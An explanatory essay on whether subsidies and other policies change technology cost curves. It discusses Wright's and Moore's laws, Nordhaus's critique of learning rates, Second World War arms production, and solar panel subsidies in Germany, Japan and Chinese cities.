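# Can policy measurably change technology cost curves? Evidence from solar panels, batteries, chips and vaccines, and what it implies for AI

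## What a cost curve is, and how to tell whether a policy changed it

A technology cost curve shows how the cost of one unit of a product, such as a solar panel, a battery or a dose of vaccine, changes over time or as producers make more of it. For many products the cost falls so regularly that forecasters extend the curve to predict future prices. Governments subsidise, require and restrict many of the same products, often hoping to make costs fall faster. It is hard to tell whether they succeed, because costs were usually falling before the policy began and might have kept falling at the same pace without it.

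If costs fall by themselves, a forecaster can extend the trend and ignore policy. If they fall because of production, the forecaster also has to predict production, including how a subsidy cut or a trade barrier would affect it. In artificial intelligence, the policies at issue are mostly ones that may slow the technology down, such as export controls on chips and safety rules, and a forecaster needs to know whether they change the trend.

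### Two laws that fit the same data

In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright published evidence that the cost of an airframe fell as the total number built went up. Economists call the relation Wright's law, the experience curve or the learning curve:

unit cost = first-unit cost × Z^(−b)

Z is cumulative production, the number of units made so far, and b measures how strongly cost responds to it. Doubling Z multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the percentage saved at each doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, the learning rate is 20%, about the figure Clancy gives for solar panels in *How useful are learning curves, really?* Ten doublings at that rate, from the first unit to the 1,024th, reduce the cost to about 11% of its starting value. Planners like the relation because it needs only two numbers. For example, the *Extension of the fusion power plant costing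 standard* (2026) uses these formulas to project the cost of later fusion plants from the cost of early ones.

The name "learning curve" suggests that learning causes costs to fall, but Thompson (2012) points out in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright was careful not to describe his results that way. Learning by doing, the cost reduction that comes from the experience of producing, does occur. Clancy describes a study in which the economists Levitt, List and Syverson followed a car plant through its first year after a redesign. The logarithm of the defect rate fell in a straight line against the logarithm of cars built. Staff traced one fault to an unevenly shaped moulded part and fixed it by adjusting the plastic. When a second shift started midway through the year, its defect rate on the first full day matched that of the first shift, so the plant had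 stored what it learned in its procedures as well as in its workers.

But other things also change as production accumulates. In *The structure of technological learning*, Atouife and Jenkins (2026) list larger factories, research, better plant design, and capital that gets cheaper as investors see less risk. For judging a policy, which of these lowered costs matters less than whether it would have happened without the extra production. For example, research that firms fund from sales depends on production, while a discovery in a university laboratory may not.

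The rival description leaves production out altogether. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* gives an average of 2,308 transistors per microprocessor in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021, a doubling every 2.03 years. In its general form, Moore's law holds that the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year, however much of it anyone makes:

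cost at time t = starting cost × e^(−mt)

Here e is the mathematical constant and m the yearly rate of decline.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both laws and several other formulas on cost and output records for 62 technologies. They fitted each formula to the early part of a record, forecast the rest and scored the errors. Wright's law forecast best, and Moore's law came close. Sahal had pointed out in 1979 why the two laws can be hard to tell apart. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate r while cost falls at a steady rate m, then cost plotted against cumulative production gives a straight line on logarithmic scales, with an exponent of m/r, whether or not one affects the other. Cumulative production did grow roughly exponentially in nearly all of the 62 records.

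Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the check on 51 technologies. In their solar data, which span about four decades, cost fell at 12.1% a year and cumulative production grew at 31.8% (both as logarithmic rates). The ratio of these rates is 0.38, the same as the exponent they fitted directly. The same arithmetic gives implausible results where output grows slowly. In nine years of data on isopropyl alcohol, an industrial solvent, cost fell about 4% a year while cumulative production rose about 2%. Read as a learning curve, the fitted exponent of 1.68 means that each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by 69%. It is more likely that something other than experience was lowering the cost.

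Booms and slumps in output mostly do not help distinguish the two laws, because cumulative production smooths them out. In the same dataset, the standard deviation of yearly growth was about 8 percentage points for methanol production and 0.4 for cumulative methanol production.

The two laws give different forecasts once growth slows. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) forecast that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if its cost keeps falling with time, and $12 to $15 if its cost depends on cumulative production. Growth has to slow, since at current rates solar and wind would supply all useful energy by around 2036. They call the gap between the two forecasts small compared with the general uncertainty of such forecasts, and consider the choice between the two laws an open question.

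Some evidence favours the time trend. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) reports a 2016 finding by Magee and colleagues that performance kept improving exponentially even in fields where the number of patents did not grow exponentially. But like a learning curve, a time trend doesn't explain the improvement. It combines the effects of science, spillovers from other technologies and growth in the scale of production, and a policy could act on any of these.

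### How a learning curve can appear without learning

Clancy imagines a solar industry in which cost falls 20% every two years for reasons unrelated to production, and each 20% price cut doubles demand. Cumulative production rises from 0.4 megawatts to 0.8 in the first two years and to 1.6 in the next two. A chart of this industry would show a learning rate of exactly 20%. Yet a government that doubled production with a subsidy would not reduce costs, because the learning rate comes entirely from the effect of lower prices on production.

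The Yale economist William Nordhaus described the general problem in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (2014). His model is short enough to follow in full. This section uses the notation of *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020), so e now stands for a property of demand.

Cost falls for two reasons. It falls at a rate a each year whatever happens in the industry; this is the outside trend, which economists call exogenous. It also falls by b percent for every 1% rise in cumulative production, and this is the true effect of experience. If g is the yearly growth of cumulative production, then

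yearly change in cost = −a − b × g

Demand grows for two reasons as well. It rises at a rate d each year by itself, as populations and incomes grow, and it rises by e percent for every 1% fall in price, where e is the price elasticity of demand. If prices follow costs and producers make what buyers want, then

yearly growth in output = d − e × (yearly change in cost)

When output grows at a steady percentage, cumulative production grows at the same percentage, so g appears in both equations and they can be solved together:

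yearly change in cost = (−a − bd) / (1 − be)

g = (ae + d) / (1 − be)

An analyst who plots cost against cumulative production measures the ratio of these two quantities:

measured exponent = (−a − bd) / (ae + d)

This equals −b, the true effect, only when a is zero. Otherwise the slope depends on all four numbers, and we can't separate them using the chart alone.

If there is no learning, with a = 0.10, b = 0, e = 1 and d = 0.20, cost falls at 10% a year and output grows at 30%, of which 10 percentage points come from falling prices. The measured exponent is −0.10/0.30, or −0.33, which gives a learning rate of 1 − 2^(−0.33), about 21%. An industry where experience has no effect on cost would therefore appear to have almost exactly the textbook learning rate for solar panels.

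Nordhaus (2011), in a workshop summary of the same title, uses milder numbers, with costs falling 1% a year for reasons other than learning and demand growing 4% a year even at constant prices. A true exponent of 0.25 is then measured as 0.40, so a learning rate of 16% is estimated as 24%. Nordhaus concludes that measured learning rates will generally be too high.

The measured exponent generally overstates the true one, but not always. With both taken as positive numbers, the measured exponent minus the true one is a(1 − be)/(ae + d). This is an overstatement as long as outside forces are lowering costs and b times e stays below 1. If outside forces are raising costs, as when raw materials become more expensive, a is negative and the error becomes an understatement. *Bending the learning curve* (Witajewski-Baltvilks, Verdolini and Tavoni, 2015) adjusts for the effect of price on demand.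 The adjustment raised the estimated learning rate for solar panels and hardly changed the one for wind turbines, so it does not always support the sceptic's case.

Putting both time and cumulative production into one regression rarely separates their effects, because the two move together so closely that small changes in method swing the result. Nordhaus tried it on productivity in the whole American non-farm business sector from 1948 to 2007. With cumulative output alone, the learning coefficient was 0.28. Adding a time trend raised it to 2.15, which would mean that each doubling of experience cuts costs by 77%. He then estimated 34 separate industries both ways, and the correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.009. Sectors and industries may be too broad to show a clean learning curve, but Nagy and colleagues had the same trouble with individual technologies. A formula combining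 time and experience fitted their past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

Whether experience causes costs to fall matters for a good deal of public spending. Suppose a technology has a measured learning rate of 20% and a subsidy quadruples its cumulative production. If experience causes the whole relation, the two doublings cut the cost by 36%. If experience accounts for only half of the exponent, 0.16 instead of 0.32, the same subsidy cuts the cost by 20%. Half is realistic and close to what Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer estimate for American weapons production in the Second World War. If experience accounts for none of it, the subsidy increases production without lowering the cost.

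Nordhaus also warns that exaggerated learning rates bias the energy models governments use to plan investment. In these models, the value of a unit built today includes the savings it will bring on every later unit. A higher learning rate increases those savings, so the models are biased toward the technology whose rate is most exaggerated.

### What a policy can do to a curve

The effect of a policy is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the policy. Suppose a product costs $100 today, its cumulative production doubles every four years, and each doubling causes its cost to fall by 20%. Without the policy, it will cost $80 in four years and $64 in eight.

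Suppose a government now subsidises the product. If it still costs $80 in year four and $64 in year eight, as it would have without the subsidy, the policy rode the curve. Perhaps the money went to people who would have bought the product anyway, so production never rose above its old path. In an industry where costs fall only with time, whatever the level of production, a subsidy rides the curve even if it doubles sales.

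If the subsidy brings the second doubling forward, so that the product costs $64 in year four, the policy has sped up the decline. The cost after two doublings is still $64, as it would have been without the subsidy, but the product reaches that cost four years sooner. Research funding can also speed up the decline, by bringing forward improvements that firms would have made later.

A policy shifts the curve when two doublings of cumulative production no longer bring the unit cost to $64. A safety rule that adds $20 of equipment to every unit would raise that cost to $84, while raising the learning rate to 30% would lower it to $49. If a policy only speeds up production, a forecaster can keep the old curve and revise the production forecast, but after a shift the old curve is wrong.

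But a change in the measured learning rate is poor evidence of a shift. If a subsidy raised the growth of demand, d, from 0.20 to 0.40 in the earlier example of an industry with no learning, the measured exponent would drop from 0.33 to 0.20 and the measured learning rate from 21% to 13%, though cost would fall exactly as fast as before. An observer might wrongly conclude that the subsidy had damaged innovation. Changes in the mix of components can also mislead. Baumgärtner and Farmer find that wind turbines have become cheaper while the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen. As turbines become a smaller share of the total cost, the learning rate for wind power as a whole declines without any change in how fast turbine makers learn.

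The first of two further questions in every case is whether the effect lasts after the policy ends. Wright's law implies that it must, since cumulative production can never go down. But Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, found that production experience in aircraft manufacturing lost its value over time and only partly carried over from one generation of an aircraft to the next. Where firms forget, a burst of subsidised output followed by a slump leaves a smaller lasting cost reduction than Wright's law predicts.

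The other question is whether the policy changed the world's curve or only who produces. A subsidy that moves a factory from one country to another may greatly benefit the country that gets it, but it adds nothing to the world's cumulative production. If knowledge crosses borders freely, it also does not make the world's costs fall faster. Atouife and Jenkins examine the opposite possibility for electrolysers, the machines that split water to make hydrogen: trade barriers and local-content rules may split one shared learning curve into several. As a rough illustration, if two blocs with equal output had never shared any knowledge, each would have half the experience of a united industry, or one doubling fewer. At a learning rate of 20%, costs in both would be 25% higher.

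### How strong the evidence is

The weakest evidence that a policy changed a cost curve is that costs fell after the policy was introduced. Costs were already falling in most of these industries, so we would expect much the same pattern if the policy had done nothing. Running a regression does not help much. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer cite a simulation by Thompson in which cost depended only on time and random disturbances, yet ordinary learning-curve regressions still found an effect of experience.

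An engineering decomposition splits the cost of a product into parts and works out how much each one contributed to the decline. In a simple version, Baumgärtner and Farmer report that since 1990 the price of solar panels and the remaining costs of building a solar plant have each fallen by about 12% a year. Wind turbine prices fell by about 4% a year, but the remaining costs of building a wind farm did not fall. The researchers suggest that turbines became cheaper largely by growing bigger, which also made them harder to install, whereas solar panels stayed much the same size. Such findings narrow down the explanations, but they don't show what would have happened without the policy. If larger factories produced half of a cost decline, for example, someone still has to show that the factories would have stayed small without the subsidy.

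Economists can address that question directly with a structural model. They write equations for how buyers choose and how firms set prices and invest, fit them to data, and then rerun the model without the policy. This produces an explicit counterfactual, in units sold and dollars per unit. The counterfactual is only as reliable as the model's inputs, and two of the most influential are again the elasticity of demand and the effect of experience. If a modeller estimates the effect of experience from an ordinary regression of cost on cumulative production, the model has Nordhaus's problem too. A careful study therefore reports how much its result changes when the effect of experience is smaller or zero.

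Comparing places that had a policy with similar places that did not requires fewer assumptions about how firms and buyers behave. But spillover, where one firm or country gains from another's experience, can hide a policy's effect. Solar panels sell at close to a single world price. Even installation costs, which differ widely between countries, move back toward the world average over about five to seven years in Baumgärtner and Farmer's data, which they interpret as knowledge spreading across borders. So a comparison between a country that subsidised solar panels and a neighbour that did not might find no difference in cost, even if the subsidy had made panels cheaper in both. Such comparisons work best for quantities, such as how many more panels people bought, and for costs that stay local.

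The strongest evidence would come from an experiment described by Clancy, in which researchers pick technologies at random, raise their production enormously, later cut some of them back to a trickle, and compare their costs with those of technologies left alone. Nobody will ever run that experiment, but an event such as a war can come close by accident, and is then called a natural experiment. The event must change demand for reasons unrelated to price, which sets e to zero in Nordhaus's model and lets a researcher estimate the cost equation by itself. It must also make production rise and fall instead of growing smoothly, so that the researcher can separate the effect of experience from the effect of time.

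Evidence this clear applies directly only to the setting it came from. Clancy thinks it carries over best to products with a settled manufacturing process that workers and engineers can improve gradually, and would not count on learning by doing where the whole manufacturing method has to change.

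## American weapons production in the Second World War

Between 1940 and 1945, American arms production came close to such a natural experiment, because demand depended little on price and output fell as well as rose. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold from 1940 to 1942, and American factories supplied American, British and Soviet forces. Military plans determined the orders. In 1940, price was one of twelve criteria for placing a contract. The March 1942 list had only three, covering speed of delivery and the use of existing plant. An official review board wrote in 1943 that in war "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Output rose steeply, levelled off in 1943 and 1944, and fell in 1945.

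In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond and colleagues used this episode to separate the effect of experience from the outside trend, with the M-20 armoured car as their example. Ford began making the car in May 1943, reached a peak of 400 a month that September, and had cut output sharply by the following spring. The labour hours per car kept falling almost throughout, so a high rate of output can't have kept them down. Plotted on logarithmic scales against the number of cars built so far, hours per car form nearly a straight line. Cumulative production doubled quickly in the first months and ever more slowly afterwards, and the savings slowed down with it. A time trend could also have reduced hours, but it should have done so by the same percentage every month.

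### Three sets of records

A single car is limited evidence, so the researchers assembled three datasets. The first has 152 monthly series of labour hours per unit. Of these, 124 cover aircraft at particular plants, 23 come from Ford's archives and are mostly for motor vehicles, and five cover ships. The second gives an early and a late unit cost for each of 523 products, from bombers to clothing. Greenwald found these costs in a formerly classified handbook in the US National Archives. The third has ten monthly indices of War Department contract prices from January 1942 to August 1945.

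Cumulative production should include what manufacturers made before the war, but nobody knows how much that was for individual models. In the *Online Appendix for "Can stimulating demand drive costs down?"*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2021) therefore estimated it for broad categories, using the ratio of prewar to wartime output. American firms built about 62,000 aircraft before the war and 296,000 during it, a ratio of 0.21. The ratio was about 2 for trucks and 0.01 for tanks. With this correction, wartime production amounts to more than six doublings of cumulative output for tanks and about 0.6 of a doubling for trucks. The researchers left the correction out of their main estimates for labour hours because it would misrepresent plants that opened late. These plants could draw on the most earlier experience, but the correction would credit them with the least because they built few units.

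They then estimated Nordhaus's cost equation on monthly changes, with the same outside trend, a, and the same effect of experience, b, for all products in a dataset. The estimates of b were 0.217 for labour hours, 0.055 for unit costs and 0.106 for contract prices, which correspond to these learning rates:

| Records | Learning rate | Outside trend, per month | Outside trend's share of the cost decline |
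|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 series | 14% | 2.2% | 33% |
| Unit costs, 523 products | 4% | 0.4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, 7 series | 7% | 0.4% | 54% |

Averaging loosely over the three, Lafond and colleagues concluded that experience and the outside trend contributed about equally, and they kept that conclusion in the version published in 2022. Adding the current rate of output to the equation made almost no difference.

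An ordinary learning-curve regression on the labour hours gives a learning rate of 20%, the same figure Wright found. The estimate of 14% is lower partly because it allows for the outside trend and partly because it compares month-to-month changes instead of levels.

Although experience accounted for about half of the decline in costs, its effect per doubling of production was small. In the unit-cost data, quadrupling cumulative production would lower costs by about 7%, compared with 36% if each doubling lowered costs by 20%. Experience accounted for as much as half partly because cumulative production grew so fast, by 7.4% a month. Had it grown by 20% a year, with the same outside trend and the same effect of experience, experience would have lowered costs by about 1% a year and the outside trend by about 5%. A modest peacetime subsidy is therefore unlikely to account for half of a cost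 decline.

### How firm the result is

The war only partly separated experience from time. The correlation between the two is 0.81 in the data on labour hours, 0.59 in the data on unit costs and 0.86 in the data on contract prices, compared with above 0.9 in all the older data on the chemical industry. The result is weakest for contract prices, where the correlation is highest. When Lafond and colleagues let each price series have its own time trend, the effect of experience disappears, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out the original figure. The same test hardly changes the effect on labour hours.

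In other tests, the outside trend accounts for more of the decline. If the regression on labour hours uses the previous month's cumulative production instead of the current month's, the effect of experience halves and the outside trend rises from 2.2% to 3.6% a month, a little over half of the total decline. Allowing for forgetting raises the trend's share from 33% to 46%. The share also depends on the estimates of pre-war experience, but the researchers think no plausible change to them would push it above about 70%. It seems safe to say that experience lowered costs, but less certain that it caused exactly half of the decline.

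Results also varied widely across products. Labour hours fell more than seven times as fast as unit costs or contract prices, in part because most of the labour series are for aircraft, whose production improved unusually quickly. The Quartermaster Corps paid rising prices during the war for clothing and other common goods, which manufacturers had made in bulk for decades. The researchers left these prices out of the joint estimate, along with the totals for larger groupings. For medical and chemical supplies, the estimated effect of experience changed sign when they added a time trend.

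They advise governments to check whether a product's costs have fallen with experience before trying to lower them by increasing demand. That is sensible, but for most products the only such evidence is an ordinary learning curve, which has all the problems the war data were meant to avoid.

### Machines, management and full factories

Studies of single wartime programmes disagree about why labour hours fell. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson 1999) reports that 16 American yards delivered 2,699 Liberty ships, a standard cargo ship, in four years, by far the largest production run of any class of ship. Economists had long treated the falling hours per ship as a classic case of learning by doing. In an earlier version of the paper, Thompson (1997) examined Calship, one of the largest yards, using records that earlier researchers did not have. He found that more capital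 per worker, lower quality, new production methods and changes in the use of capacity accounted for virtually all of the productivity gain. He measured quality by the probability that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger its crew.

Thompson (2001), the published article of the same title, is more cautious. It finds that the estimated rate of learning is sensitive to the data on capital, and that part of the yards' gain came at the expense of quality. This doesn't show that demand had no effect, since orders for ships may well have caused the yards to invest. But hours per ship exaggerate the fall in cost if machines replaced workers, and they don't reflect the greater risk that a ship would crack.

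The labour-hours dataset has the same weakness. Hours and costs can diverge widely, as they did for Boeing's B-17 bomber. Mishina reports in *Learning by New Experiences* (1999) that labour per airframe at Boeing's Plant No. 2 in Seattle fell 89%, from 142,837 hours in September 1941 to 15,316 in August 1944. The price the government paid for a B-17 fell by only 40% between the first and last mass-produced versions, because materials made up most of the cost. The later aircraft also carried more armament.

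Machines explain little of the fall in labor hours per bomber at this plant. Boeing had made 96% of its wartime investment there by the end of 1942, and the number of production workers peaked in February 1942. The workers did not become more skilled either, because many experienced ones enlisted or became supervisors, and recruits with little factory experience replaced them. Yet the plant, which was equipped to build 75 bombers a month, delivered 362 in March 1944. Mishina mainly credits the managers who coordinated production. They reduced rework and waiting, and the average time work spent in the plant fell from 1.48 months in late 1942 to 0.48 months in 1944.

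When Boeing cut production of the B-17 in 1944, hours per airframe rose again, to 21,357 in December. Cumulative production cannot explain a rise, because it never goes down. Mishina found that the highest monthly output reached so far predicted hours much better, and that cumulative production added nothing once the regression included this peak. Under this explanation, called "learning by stretching", a subsidy that held output steady would not lower costs even as cumulative production grew, because new savings would come only from pushing output past its previous peak. Part of the savings would also be lost when output fell.

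The M-20 is a counterexample, since its hours kept falling after output dropped. Boeing was also converting the plant to build another bomber, the B-29, during the cutback, which may have disrupted work on the B-17. Lafond and colleagues report that Mishina's finding does not generalise in their data. But their regressions test the current rate of output rather than the highest rate so far, so they don't settle whether stretching matters elsewhere.

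Ilzetzki's *Learning by Necessity* (2023) covers the whole American aircraft industry, with 61 plants and 83 models, and questions whether wartime demand was independent of productivity. Strategy determined whether the military bought more bombers or more fighters, but the military then directed orders to the plants it expected to deliver fastest. Ordinary learning-curve regressions on these data show signs of reverse causation. This is a serious objection to plant-level estimates, and most of the labour series used by Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer are plant-level.

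To get around the problem, Ilzetzki measured demand for each production line by the output of all other plants making the same broad type of aircraft. If the military needed more bombers, every bomber plant faced higher demand, whatever its own record. Each extra 1% of demand raised productivity by about a third of a percent. The productivity measure counts capital as well as labour and adjusts for how intensively a plant used its equipment, so adding machines can't explain the result the way it can for the Liberty ships.

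The productivity gains were largest in factories that were already busy. In the year after a rise in demand, productivity grew 60% to 100% more in plants that had been using their capacity heavily at the start of the war than in others. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity". A plant with idle machines can meet new orders by running them, but a plant already at capacity has to find a better way to work. Busy plants sent more work to outside suppliers and were better at limiting absenteeism, and there is suggestive evidence that strong demand led them to adopt production-line methods. These findings fit Mishina's account of Boeing. The American economy was close to full employment by the end of 1941, and the findings suggest that a subsidy would reduce costs less in an industry with a lot of spare capacity.

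### Limits of the wartime evidence

Lafond and colleagues do not try to identify which mechanism lowered costs. Their estimate of the effect of experience includes the effects of anything that grew along with a product's own output, such as workers' practice, better management or investment. They had no monthly research figures for each product, and federal research spending was growing fast. If that research made weapons cheaper, the regression probably overstates both the effect of experience and the outside trend.

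The outside trend may also differ from what would have happened in peacetime. "Outside" means only that the trend does not depend on how much of a given product firms had made, so government research and production methods that spread between factories would count towards it, even if the war brought them about. A test for such spillovers, which added total war production to the equation, gave inconsistent results. The war as a whole may therefore have lowered costs by more than the effect of experience alone.

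The records end in 1945, so they cannot show whether the savings lasted once demand collapsed. They also come mostly from the mass production of fixed designs. Boeing froze the basic design of the B-17 after 134 aircraft and then built 6,847 more, and the air force fitted many types of aircraft with their weapons at separate centres so that factories would not have to keep changing what they made. Many of the learning curves that matter for policy today span successive designs, and the wartime estimates provide little evidence of how much production experience carries over from one design to the next.

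## Solar panels: subsidies to buyers, makers and researchers

The record for solar panels covers five decades, almost all in peacetime, and many successive designs. Panel prices fell from roughly $100 per watt of capacity in the mid-1970s to roughly 25 cents now, in 2024 dollars, according to the price series in *Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2025).

Governments supported solar power throughout, but at first on a small scale. The American government funded research and bought panels from the mid-1970s, and Japan began subsidising rooftop systems in 1994. In 2000 Germany introduced a generous feed-in tariff, which guarantees people who buy panels a price for their electricity, locked in when they invest. Many countries copied it. Chinese cities started subsidising the industry in 2007.

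Solar panel costs were falling long before the large subsidies. In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) estimate what panels cost to make, excluding changes in profit margins. In 2015 dollars, the cost per watt was $29.07 in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012. Of the $28 fall, $25 came before 2001. The annual rate of decline rose slightly, from about 9% before 2001 to about 11% afterwards. Extending the earlier trend from 2001 gives $1.46 for 2012, about 35% above the paper's estimate for that year.

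According to *The impact of policy on technology innovation and cost reduction*, a working paper from Imperial College, forecasts based on learning curves and expert opinion had expected solar panels to cost $1 per watt by 2030. The price reached that level in 2012, and only one forecast, from 2006, had correctly predicted the year. If the others underestimated how fast production would grow, subsidies may explain their error. But a failed forecast is weak evidence of what would have happened without the subsidies.

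### Where the savings came from

Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik started from an engineering formula for the cost of a panel:

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + plant costs) / (watts per panel × yield)

Yield is the share of production without faults. Plant costs are labour, electricity, maintenance and wear on equipment. The formula assumes they fall by about 17% per panel when a factory doubles in size. The researchers filled in the formula for 1980, 2001 and 2012.

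Each change's contribution is harder to measure because their effects multiply. Efficiency, the share of sunlight that a panel turns into electricity, rose from 8% to 13% between 1980 and 2001. That alone would have cut the 1980 cost by 38%, or about $11 per watt. But panels also came to use less silicon and cheaper materials, which left less cost for higher efficiency to reduce. The method multiplies the logarithm of each change by an average of the costs it affected over the period. By this measure, efficiency accounts for $5.96 per watt, or 24% of the decline to 2001.

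| Change | Share of decline, 1980–2001 | Share of decline, 2001–2012 | Credited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher efficiency | 24% | 12% | Research |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% | Half research, half scale |
| Lower price of silicon | 18% | 3% | Chip industry, later scale |
| Thinner wafers and less wasted silicon | 15% | 8% | Research |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% | Research |
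| Larger factories | 8% | 36% | Scale |
| Higher yield | 7% | 7% | Learning by doing |
| Other changes in plant costs | −5% | 4% | Not assigned |

Kavlak and colleagues attribute 59% of the decline in panel costs between 1980 and 2012 to research, 22% to scale and 7% to learning by doing. They estimate that at most 23% came from developments outside the solar industry. Until the mid-2000s, for example, panel makers mostly used silicon that the chip industry had rejected. Scale mattered much more after 2001 because factories grew much faster. A typical factory made 1 megawatt of panels a year in 1980, 13 megawatts in 2001 and 1,000 megawatts in 2012.

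The researchers then credit policies that expanded the market with about 60% of the decline. They include all the savings from scale and learning by doing, and half of those from research, because they assume that firms paid for half the research and that firms' research was as productive as the government's. If private research had achieved nothing, the share would be about a third. The same method gives about 57% for 1980–2001 and 75% for 2001–2012, so the overall figure mostly reflects the years before the largest subsidies.

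Both steps require considerable judgement. For the same period, an earlier decomposition by Gregory Nemet attributed 46% of the decline to larger factories, while Kavlak and colleagues attribute 8%. They say the figures differ because Nemet let factory size affect all costs, including materials, and left out materials other than silicon. The 60% attributed to policy also includes every saving from a larger market, as if nobody would otherwise have bought panels, built bigger factories or paid for research. People bought panels without subsidies, for satellites and for places far from the grid, so the policies' true share is probably lower.

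### How panel makers responded to subsidised demand

*Demanding Innovation* (Gerarden, 2022) uses a structural model to estimate how many panels people would have bought without subsidies from 2010 to 2015, and how manufacturers would have responded. The average panel price fell by 75% over that period. The paper uses quarterly data on 15 firms with about 70% of the world market for conventional silicon panels, and divides their sales between Germany, Japan, the United States and the rest of the world.

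Sales rose and fell with the subsidies. Japanese sales were low in 2010 and 2011, rose once the government introduced a feed-in tariff after the Fukushima nuclear accident, and fell in 2015 when it lowered the tariff, even though panels were still getting cheaper. German sales fell after mid-2012 as the government cut its tariff.

The model begins with demand. In the main estimates, a 1% fall in price raised sales by 1.3% to 2.5%, depending on the market. Gerarden then infers each firm's costs from its market share. Panels from different makers are close substitutes, so a firm that sells more than its rivals at the same price probably has lower costs. Firms with more efficient panels had somewhat lower costs, since these panels need less material per watt.

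The last part of the model covers firms' decisions to innovate. Firms improved their best panel's efficiency slightly less than once a year, although the model implies that more frequent improvements would have raised their profits from sales. Improvements must therefore have been expensive, and Gerarden estimates that each cost about $109 million, with a confidence interval from $56 million to $202 million. A firm in a smaller market earns less from each improvement, so it makes fewer of them.

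Without the subsidies, people would have bought 51% less solar capacity over the six years if costs had still fallen as they did, and 78% less if firms had also innovated less. A model that takes innovation as given therefore underestimates the subsidies' effect on sales by about a third.

But the 78% depends on a large extrapolation. The model covers only improvements in efficiency, which explain 3% to 32% of the fall in production costs, depending on the regression. Gerarden built the model on a regression at the low end of that range and assumed that subsidies had lowered all other costs in the same proportion. Allowing for innovation more than doubles the estimated economic benefits of the subsidies with this assumption, but raises them by only 4% without it.

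The larger figure also looks high given how fast costs fell earlier. In that scenario, prices fall only about a third as much as they did, or about 25% in five years, which is 5% a year. Costs fell by 9% a year between 1980 and 2001, when subsidies were much smaller. Perhaps the easy savings had run out by 2010 and the industry could no longer rely on the chip industry's cast-offs, but it would still be surprising if the underlying decline had slowed that much.

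Of the extra panels that people bought because German subsidies had encouraged innovation, 86% went to buyers outside Germany. This result depends less on the size of the effect. The same firms sold everywhere, so an improvement that German demand had made worthwhile also lowered prices in Japan and the United States.

### Subsidies in 43 Chinese cities

Chinese solar production grew by 76% a year between 2004 and 2013, and by 2019 Chinese firms made 63% of the world's panels. City governments provided most of the support for manufacturers. They control local land, and their officials compete for promotion by raising growth. Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues searched a database of Chinese laws and regulations and found 78 city subsidies for solar power. By 2020, 43 of China's 358 cities had introduced at least one. Hefei, for instance, paid 12% of the cost of new production lines, and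 Guilin gave firms 10,000 yuan for a certified research centre.

Simply comparing these cities with the rest would be misleading, because cities with a promising solar industry may have been more likely to subsidise it. A standard remedy is to compare changes instead of levels, a method called difference-in-differences. If patents rise by ten in the subsidised cities and by four elsewhere, the estimated effect is six patents. This estimate is correct only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the subsidy.

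The researchers used a refinement called synthetic difference-in-differences, which makes that condition more plausible. They grouped the subsidised cities by the year their subsidies started. For each group they built a comparison city, a weighted average of cities that never had a subsidy. They chose the weights so that its path before the subsidy ran roughly parallel to the group's, and counted any later change in the gap between the two as the effect of the subsidy.

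Patenting by solar firms rose by 64%, or 8.4 extra patents a year in an average city that would otherwise have had 13.1. The effect grew over time and was still present after 13 years. The increase is similar when the researchers weight patents by later citations, and they find no significant effect on design patents, the least valuable kind. Both results are evidence against the increase coming from worthless filings, which are a concern because Chinese patents are easier to get than American or European ones. The number of firms, their revenue, production capacity and exports also rose.

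The effects differed greatly by type of subsidy:

| Subsidy | Cities by 2020 | Patents | Number of solar firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| To buyers | 30 | +27% (not significant) | +3% (not significant) |
| To production | 19 | +139% | +46% |
| To production and innovation together | 10 | +189% | +51% |

This comparison can show that subsidies to buyers did little for manufacturers in the same city, but not whether they encouraged innovation overall. A buyer in Beijing can choose panels from any city, so a Beijing subsidy raises demand for manufacturers throughout China, including those in the comparison cities. The comparison also can't detect the effect of national feed-in tariffs, because they reached every city. Its result is therefore compatible with Gerarden's finding that buyer subsidies did a lot for manufacturers worldwide.

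We can also learn little from the data about innovation subsidies by themselves, because every city that had one also subsidised production. On the researchers' logarithmic scale, the difference in patenting between the last two rows is smaller than the standard error of either estimate, so it could easily be chance.

### How far to trust the city results

In slides for a July 2026 talk on *Ray of Hope?*, Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that some outcomes had mild trends before the subsidies began. Cities that were already pulling ahead may have kept doing so without subsidies. The synthetic comparison is meant to address this, but for the first subsidies, in 2007, the researchers had only three earlier years to match, which is too few to rule out that the subsidized cities would have pulled ahead anyway.

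Subsidies can also distort the comparison by affecting cities that do not have them. The comparison would overstate the national effect if a subsidy took business from those cities, and understate it if the subsidy spread knowledge to them. The spread of knowledge seems to have the larger effect, since a subsidy in one city raised patenting in neighbouring cities by about 45%.

We don't know how long the gains would last without subsidies. The database often doesn't record when a subsidy ended, and most cities that reported this still had one at the end of the period. The effect after 13 years may therefore depend on the subsidies continuing throughout.

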